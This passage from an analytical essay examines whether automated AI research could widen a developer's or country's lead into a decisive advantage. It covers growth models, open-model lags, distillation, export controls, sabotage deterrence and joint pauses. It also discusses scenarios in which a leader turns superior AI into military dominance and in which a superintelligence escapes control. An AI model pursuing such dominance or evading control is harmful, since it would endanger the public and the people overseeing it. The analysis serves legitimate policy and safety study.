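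Companies also have to decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks today's agents mostly make local improvements that use less than $1 million of resources a day, and that managers are unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of computing entirely on their own. Lambert expects this to slow progress only slightly. It may matter more for safety, since each decision about a large budget gives people a chance to stop a project.

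Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But estimates of r already include the rising difficulty of research, and λ already includes some duplication, so we should not subtract these losses from r a second time. Lambert gives good reasons to expect less than a perfect loop, but without estimating how large any of these losses are, he cannot show that the remaining feedback is too weak to accelerate progress.

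A reader who replied to an earlier post on Interconnects gives a chance of more than 20% that AI will fully automate research engineering within a few years. The reader estimates that unassisted people might then need about five years to build AI that could do all AI research, or 20 months if automated engineers made the work three times as fast. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubts that faster engineering would help so much, because the missing step may be a new kind of AI, and agents that are excellent at small improvements might not find it.

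Evidence since Lambert's post does not settle the disagreement. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is more than a minor gain, but this is consistent with the linear progress Lambert describes if the new pace now holds steady.

### Is electricity the only limit?

A company needs chips as well as electricity to run more agents, although Schmidt claims that electricity is the only limit. Having more agents also doesn't mean that research speeds up by the same factor. Going from a thousand researchers to a million agents multiplies the workforce by a thousand, but if the agents were as good as the researchers and computing for experiments stayed fixed, the formula for research effort gives anything from no increase to a 330-fold increase.

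More electricity and chips would relieve part of the problem, because the company could run more experiments alongside its extra agents. But the added computing power would do much less to shorten a long training run, make identical agents think differently, or help managers choose which expensive idea to back.

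## How could faster improvement turn a small lead into a large one?

A company that trails its rival by six months may face a modest gap or an enormous one, depending on how much progress developers make in six months. Limits on chips, training time and human attention slow every developer, so they do not determine the size of the gap.

### Six months on a steady line

When two developers improve at the same constant rate,

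capability gap = slope × time lead

Anthropic's capability index provides three rates of improvement to try: the rate before the jump at Claude Mythos Preview and two estimates of the rate after it.

| Slope, in index points a year | Gap if the leader is six months ahead |
|---|---|
| 15.5 (before the jump) | About 8 points |
| 28.8 (lower estimate afterwards) | About 14 points |
| 67.4 (higher estimate afterwards) | About 34 points |

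In every row, the follower reaches the leader's current level in six months. The last row is only an illustration, because its slope depends almost entirely on one model.

In Schmidt's version, the leader starts improving faster while the follower continues at the old rate. Suppose the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year once a developer's agents are capable enough to do much of the research, and the leader reaches that level six months before the follower. Over those six months, the leader gains 14.4 points and the follower gains 7.75, so the gap grows from about 8 points to about 14. Then the follower reaches the same level and uses its own agents to improve at 28.8 points a year too. The gap stops growing, and the leader is still six months ahead.

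The leader's advantage therefore grows only for a period as long as its original head start. It keeps growing after that only if the rate of improvement continues to rise or something prevents the follower from reaching the same rate.

### Two identical developers

To see how a lead would change if software efficiency doubled faster and faster, we can divide the leader's efficiency by the follower's. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, a six-month lead equals 6 / 4.5, or about 1.33, doublings, so the leader is always 2^1.33, or about 2.5, times as efficient.

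Now let both developers follow the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues use as an example. The first doubling again takes 4.5 months, but each later one is shorter. The follower does everything the leader did, exactly six months later. With λ − β at 0.39, the growth equation becomes dA/dt = *c* × A^1.39. If efficiency starts at 1, the solution is

A(*t*) = (1 − *t* / *T*)^(−1/0.39)

where *t* is the number of months since the start and *T* is the month in which the equation gives infinite efficiency. The first doubling fixes *T*. Since A is 2 when *t* is 4.5, 1 − 4.5/*T* must equal 2^(−0.39), or about 0.763, which makes *T* about 19 months. The follower is at the point that the leader passed six months earlier, so

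leader's efficiency / follower's efficiency = ((25 − *t*) / (19 − *t*))^2.564

In month 12 this is (13/7)^2.564, or about 4.9. In month 15 it is (10/4)^2.564, or about 10.5, and in month 17 it is (8/2)^2.564, or about 35. The last column of the table applies the same method to the example in which r is 0.7 and progress fades.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Leader's advantage | Advantage if progress is steady | Advantage if progress fades |
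|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.9 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 15 | 54 | 5.2 | 10.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 17 | 320 | 9.2 | 35 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |

The follower stays six months behind throughout. In month 17 its efficiency is 9.2, which the leader had in month 11. But the 35-fold gap in efficiency is about five doublings, which would have taken almost two years at the original pace. If better software helps as much as more computing power, the gap on Epoch AI's scale would grow from about 6 points to about 23.

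A shorter lead grows in the same way. A developer two months ahead would be 1.4 times as efficient as its rival on the steady path, but 5.9 times as efficient in month 17 of the accelerating path.

These figures depend heavily on the inputs, and λ in this example is implausibly high. If we keep r the same but set λ to 0.6, the leader is only 3.8 times ahead in month 17 and takes almost three years to get 35 times ahead.

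Ord briefly mentions the widening gap as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely even when the rival is only a few months behind. The gap would stop growing if progress settled at a fast but steady rate, which Ord thinks is plausible, but its size would depend on that rate. If software efficiency doubled ten times as often as it does now, a six-month lead would equal about 13 doublings, or a 10,000-fold advantage. If each round of improvement took three months and brought one doubling, the same lead would equal two doublings, or a fourfold advantage.

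### What makes the time lead longer

The follower in the table has the same chips as the leader and makes the same discoveries. Suppose instead that it has fewer chips and improves half as fast as the leader did at every level of efficiency. The leader reached 13 times its starting efficiency in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and takes 24 months to reach the same level, so it arrives in month 30. The time lead has grown from six months to 18.

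The time lead would grow just as much without any acceleration. If a leader on a steady path takes 12 months to reach some level of capability, a rival moving at half the speed takes 24, which adds 12 months to the lead. Acceleration increases the capability gap that each month of the lead represents, but the lead gets longer only if the rival takes more time than the leader to make the same progress.

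Computing power is the most obvious source of such a difference, and it is central to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025). He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems at first. He wrote that it was unclear whether this situation would last, but that there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help make smarter AI.

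Anthropic made the case more firmly in *2028* (2026). More chips let a developer run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, and this feedback strengthens as models do more of the research. Anthropic puts the American lead over China at several months or more. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. At 28.8 points a year, that would be a gap of 29 to 58 points. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but the arithmetic supports its basic point that a large, lasting advantage in chips could lengthen a lead, which starting first does not do by itself.

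Secrecy can also change the lead by slowing a follower that has relied on published research or on studying its rival's products. It would not slow the follower in the table, which makes every discovery for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that companies will release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use the resources to make faster progress. Fewer releases would make copying harder, but would also reduce the sales that help pay for the leader's chips.

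A leader can also hinder its rivals directly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI research might automate itself. In this scenario, the American government draws up a plan to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to the leader. This would raise the leader's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and leave the other American companies little to compete with.

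### Two months behind in *AI 2027*

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. By August 2027 DeepCent, which has stolen one of OpenBrain's models, is two months behind. AI systems make algorithmic research at DeepCent ten times as fast as it would be without them, and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain.

Like the follower in the table, DeepCent is where its rival was two months earlier, since OpenBrain's own figure was ten in June. The difference between their current figures therefore doesn't show that OpenBrain's lead in time is growing. Chips might lengthen that lead. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power, and the United States has just tightened its export restrictions, so AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen.

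In September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, a two-month lead equals almost nine years of progress at the old pace. Officials and executives who want to slow down have to weigh their worries about the AI's behaviour against the fact that a rival is still only two months behind. A summary on the AI 2027 website concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. Other countries would then have to reach an agreement with it, go to war or in effect surrender.

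*AI 2027* is a scenario, and its numbers are forecasts rather than measurements. It gave 2027 as the single most likely year, but its median estimates were somewhat later. It is useful here because it sets out the steps from a two-month lead to a decisive one, so readers can see which steps they doubt.

### When a brief gap is enough

A follower six months behind will eventually have whatever the leader has now, so a wide gap is decisive only if the leader can do something in the meantime that the follower cannot undo.

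Some capabilities appear only once AI reaches a certain level. Suppose an AI system can break into a rival's military networks once its developer's software is 50 times as efficient as at the start. On the accelerating path, the leader gets this ability in about month 15 and the follower in month 21. On the steady path, they get it in about months 25 and 31. Either way, only the leader has it for six months. Acceleration still helps the leader, because the leader gains more new abilities in those six months and the follower has to defend itself with AI much weaker than the leader's.

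The second point is central to Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He considers the objection that countries could defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks with drones and computer defences of their own, and replies that these would work only if those countries had comparably powerful AI. Since each generation of AI can help to build the next, he fears a "runaway advantage" in which the leader extends its lead and others struggle to catch up. His argument is weaker where older defences still work, though he doubts that even nuclear weapons would be a reliable deterrent.

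Cyberattacks are the usual example because they need little new hardware. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Anthropic says that within weeks a government could deploy a new ability to find software vulnerabilities or coordinate drones. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

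Defenders can use AI in cyberspace too, and Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace there. This is less likely if only the attacker has the best AI, or if the defender's staff are slow to install the fixes its AI finds. Biology favours the attacker more clearly. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

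The gap would be widest if the leader finished its intelligence explosion before the follower's began. In the scenario Astral Codex Ten describes, the leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open-source AI, and the whole intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. So developers who rely on open-source models could still be using ordinary AI when the leader has superintelligence.

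Forethought roughly estimates how different the two would be. A company might begin with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a millionfold increase in effective computing, it might have 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass top human experts at research by about three times the margin between those experts and average ones. These speculative numbers build on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A six-month lead would rarely produce such a difference, because the follower would also be well into its own explosion.

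### From capability to power

A leader whose software is 35 times as efficient can run about 35 times as many agents on the same chips, or train more capable ones. That does not give it 35 times as much military or economic power, because it still has to turn the agents' work into something that affects its rivals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A follower could be years behind in software and still catch up before a factory built the leader's first new weapon. Chan and colleagues add that new materials need supply chains and that regulations take time to satisfy, so even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much.

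Armed forces would struggle to absorb such fast progress. In a document on international security, OpenAI considers what would happen if military science advanced by a century every decade. Before the United States deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines, science would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected at the end of that submarine's working life. These submarines deter attack only while they are hard to find, so rapid progress in detecting them could be dangerous. But the leader would have the same problem, because its own forces also take decades to plan, buy and build equipment.

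Countries also differ in how well they use the AI they have. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argues that China could gain a commanding lead even if its AI were only as good as America's, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. Anthropic similarly warns that China could make up for slightly weaker AI by adopting it faster and selling it cheaply around the world. The company therefore thinks the competition has no end point. These warnings support its case for a larger American lead, but they also imply that a small lead in AI may not matter much by itself.

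A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. A rival whose AI research was attacked could still retaliate in other ways. A company has fewer options than a government because it has no army and cannot legally sabotage its competitors. It could, however, extend a temporary lead by winning customers and spending the revenue on chips.

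### How a follower could close the gap

Forethought gives about a 40% chance that software progress will slow down after the initial jump from automating research. If it does, the follower gains on the leader in capability even though it stays six months behind in time. In the example where progress fades, the leader's advantage falls from 2.4 times in month 6 to 1.8 times in month 17 and 1.3 times after five years.

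Accelerating progress must also reach a limit eventually. Suppose software can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. On the accelerating path, the leader reaches this limit late in month 18, when it is about 85 times ahead. The follower reaches it six months later, and the two are then equal. The leader is more than ten times ahead for about seven months. In reality, progress would probably slow gradually near the limit, so the largest gap would be smaller.

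A note in *AI 2027* makes a similar calculation. If human researchers would have reached the limits of progress after another five to ten years, AI that made research 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival two months behind would reach them about two months after the leader. Unless the leader did something decisive in that time, its faster research would have given it only a brief advantage.

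The leader could stay ahead at the limit if it had more chips, because equally good software on twice as many chips runs twice as many agents. But Ord points out that an explosion could stall early because of weaknesses in the AI that started it, so the two developers may reach different limits. A follower that began with a better design could then finish ahead.

The first company to automate its research may also get a smaller speed-up than the second. For example, two companies might be level when one hands its research to agents and begins to improve at four times the old pace. After six months, it would have made two years' worth of progress at that old pace, while its rival would have made six months' worth. If the rival then automated its research with better agents and improved at eight times the old pace, it would close the 18-month gap by four months every month and overtake the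 leader after four and a half months. These numbers are invented, but companies do differ in ways that affect the speed-up, such as how many chips they have for experiments.

New methods can also bring competitors closer together. Amodei observed that when companies began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 produced huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models at about the same time, though he expected this to end as spending rose. If research agents discovered another method that was cheap at first, a company that was behind could adopt it early, and its lag on the old method would matter little.

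Shorter rounds of improvement would help a follower as well. If each round doubles efficiency and takes the leader three months but the follower only two, the follower gains half a doubling on the leader every three months. A six-month lead is two doublings at the leader's pace, so the follower would catch up after a year.

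## Could rivals catch up or stop the leader?

At the end of 2026, the leading American laboratories are weeks or months apart, and the best Chinese models are about three to eight months behind them, depending on the test. Automated research could widen these gaps unless followers keep learning from the leader, as they do now, or find a way to stop the leader.

### How large are the leads?

First place on the Epoch index changed hands at least seven times between November 2025 and November 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all held it, but none for much more than three months at a time. Some of these changes mean little. For example, GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide.

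Public scores can also hide a lead. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it already had Mythos Preview, which the general public could not use. Mythos Preview was about five points further above the trend on Anthropic's own index, or about four months of progress at the old rate of 15.5 points a year. Judged by Opus 4.7 alone, Anthropic seemed to be two months behind Google, because Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released eight weeks earlier.

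Followers hold models back too, so the lead that matters is

true lead = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where the delay is the time between building a model and releasing it. If the public lag is three months, the leader waits five months to release and the follower waits one, the true lead is seven months. Outsiders rarely know either delay.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest followers to measure, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, May 2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January. Converting points into months is only a rough guide, because the frontier rises by 14 or 15 points a year on this index, and at that pace eight points would take more than six months.

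Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index to find when a public closed model first matched each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and the model had not changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

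Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time-horizon data. It also reports that horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR can no longer measure the best closed models reliably, which may make closed models' growth look slower than it is. Mozilla has also long championed open software. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

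The lag looks longer on tests that developers have not seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. The table gives some of CAISI's results as percentages of tasks solved. PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public.

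| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

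*How far behind are open models?* reports a similar split, with open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Part of the difference may come from the testing, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside providers, whose bugs can lower the scores. But the gap is also wide on subjects that few developers would train for. On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking.

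AI research consists largely of unfamiliar problems, so the longer lags are probably better estimates of how far behind a follower's research agents would be.

### How followers learn from a leader

Sometimes a follower can catch up just by knowing that something works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, which Raschka puts at 130 days behind OpenAI. DeepSeek then published its method, so other developers did not have to work one out themselves.

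A researcher who joins a rival can also explain which ideas failed, information that published papers often leave out. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list returning staff and espionage among the ways American work reaches Chinese developers. They also list smuggled computing, purchased training environments, distillation and the use of American models as research assistants.

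A follower that rents the leader's models gets some of the same speed-up. If Claude makes Anthropic's engineers several times as productive, it can also help engineers at any rival that has an account. The leader can refuse to sell to certain customers or weaken what it sells. Anthropic has already limited one model's abilities in frontier AI research.

A rival could catch up to the leader's current model in a day by stealing its weights. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would get the model's full capabilities, but not the computers to run it or the staff who know how to train the next one.

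Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed way for a follower to catch up. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers that look right, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is especially useful for problems the weaker model never solves, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. At $25 per million tokens, a million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

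In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks that July.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers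 called it one factor among several.

The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they cannot show how much it contributes. Measuring that would require training two copies of a model, one with the American outputs and one without. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late, but American companies tightened their blocks on distillation at about the same time as Washington tightened its rules on computing, so the delay could be due to either or both.

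Most of these channels depend on the leader selling its best models. If it kept its best research agents in-house, rivals could not rent them and could distil only the weaker models it still sold. Departing employees might also have less to pass on, because agents would have made more of the discoveries and fewer people would understand the details. Theft would become more tempting, since the weights of such an agent would contain much of the research skill that rivals could no longer hire away. A follower that had relied on copying could therefore fall behind quickly as the leader sped up, even if the gap had been stable for years.

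### Computing is harder to copy

A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's agents would still need computers to run them and test their ideas. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and ends in early 2025, so the actual shares today may differ.

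Anthropic's figure for the American advantage over China under tighter export controls is 11 times as many chips. With identical agents, a follower at that disadvantage could run one-eleventh as many agents and experiments as the leader. Under Redwood's formula, its own research would go at one-eleventh of the leader's speed. The formula may not hold for differences this large, but the follower would have to keep copying the leader to stay close.

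So far, copying and clever engineering have made up for much of the followers' shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It estimates that GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took about 11 times as many, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 points lower than GPT-5. A follower evidently needs much less computing to reach a level that someone else has already reached, but this does little to help it reach a new level first.

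American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so some rent computing abroad, which new US rules now restrict too. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

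Slower releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If a company is two months behind at each release and releases every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. If it releases once a year, the average is eight months. Other Chinese developers may fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases, though they would face the same chip rules. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American leaders.

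Reuters points out that distillation weakens export controls because it gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of computing that American companies paid for. A government that wanted to preserve a lead would have to restrict both distillation and exports, and also stop its own companies' model weights from leaking.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader. Soon after his Bloomberg interview, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

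Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly sabotage training runs, attack the data centre's power supply or computers and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Because every state could do this, none would make an all-out bid for dominance. They think this already describes relations between the great powers. To keep the standoff stable, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate and build large data centres away from cities. They also want states to keep chips and model weights out of terrorists' hands, and to make more chips at home.

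Deterrence works only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed a red line. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI lacks the clear red lines and dependable monitoring of the nuclear standoff. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a similar objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and added that waiting for signs of recursive self-improvement could leave too little time to respond.

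Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only tentatively estimate how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and satellite images might not help, because a software-only acceleration might not need new buildings. The service might act too late if it waited for certainty, or bomb an ordinary data centre if it acted on suspicion.

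It is also unclear how long sabotage would delay a project. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, which take time to replace, but the leader can keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, because MAIM would require a country to strike first, on uncertain evidence, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. The target might have nuclear weapons and treat the strike as an act of war.

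Supporters can reply that a threat can work without being certain. A company that thought it had a one-in-five chance of losing its largest data centre might spread out its computers, slow down or let inspectors in. Slowing down or letting inspectors in would reassure its rivals, but spreading out its computers would not, and it would make the next threat less effective.

Chan and colleagues recommend that states run war games and clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. They do not endorse a particular form of deterrence.

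### Slowing down together

A negotiated slowdown would make sabotage unnecessary. Favaro and Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. They think a pause by one company alone would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who leads.

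The main difficulty with an agreement to pause is verifying compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors check each other's missiles, but Favaro and Clark note that such arrangements took decades to build. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run research agents. An inspector who only counted chips would not notice a company moving half of them from customers to research. Whoever cheated might also take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

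Chan and colleagues propose preparing some of the tools now, including closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research and ways to pause particular computing jobs there. They warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

American companies could slow down together without China, but only for as long as their lead allowed. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think the current gap between American and Chinese models matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed. That change depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data. If American companies stopped completely with a six-month lead, Chinese developers would catch up in a year if they could progress at half the American pace by themselves, or in two years at a quarter of the American pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular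 attention to distillation because it may matter a lot and be relatively easy to reduce.

This gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to protect their lead first. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic urged the US government in July 2026 to tighten export controls. A longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but they could just as easily use it to extend the lead further. Chinese officials have no obvious way to tell which an American company intends.

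### If everyone believes the lead is decisive

A developer's choice to race or slow down depends on what it thinks would happen if it fell behind. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 10 and racing at 6, whatever its rival does. If it slows while the rival races, it gets some lower value *L*. When it believes the rival will slow with probability *p*, it should slow if

10*p* + *L*(1 − *p*) > 6

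If falling behind is merely bad for business, *L* might be 4, and the company should slow whenever it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If it believes the winner will dominate everyone else, *L* might be −30, and it should slow only if it is more than 90% sure the rival will too. The company prefers a joint slowdown in both cases, and the technology is the same. Good verification matters so much because it can raise *p* without anyone having to trust a competitor.

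The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is familiar. Pachocki's reason for pursuing recursive self-improvement is that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China racing to build more powerful models while both express concern about the risks.

A follower can become more dangerous if it believes a short lead will become permanent. A country that expects to stay six months behind for the foreseeable future can accept that, as many countries do in other technologies. If it expects those six months to become a permanent disadvantage, it has a reason to steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres while it still can. Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to make threats or take pre-emptive action.

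The spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. A leader that sold its best models to everyone would give its rivals less reason to attack, but it would lose some of its lead and give more people access to dangerous capabilities. If it kept those models secret, its rivals would have to guess how far ahead it was, and a government afraid of being shut out for good might assume the worst.
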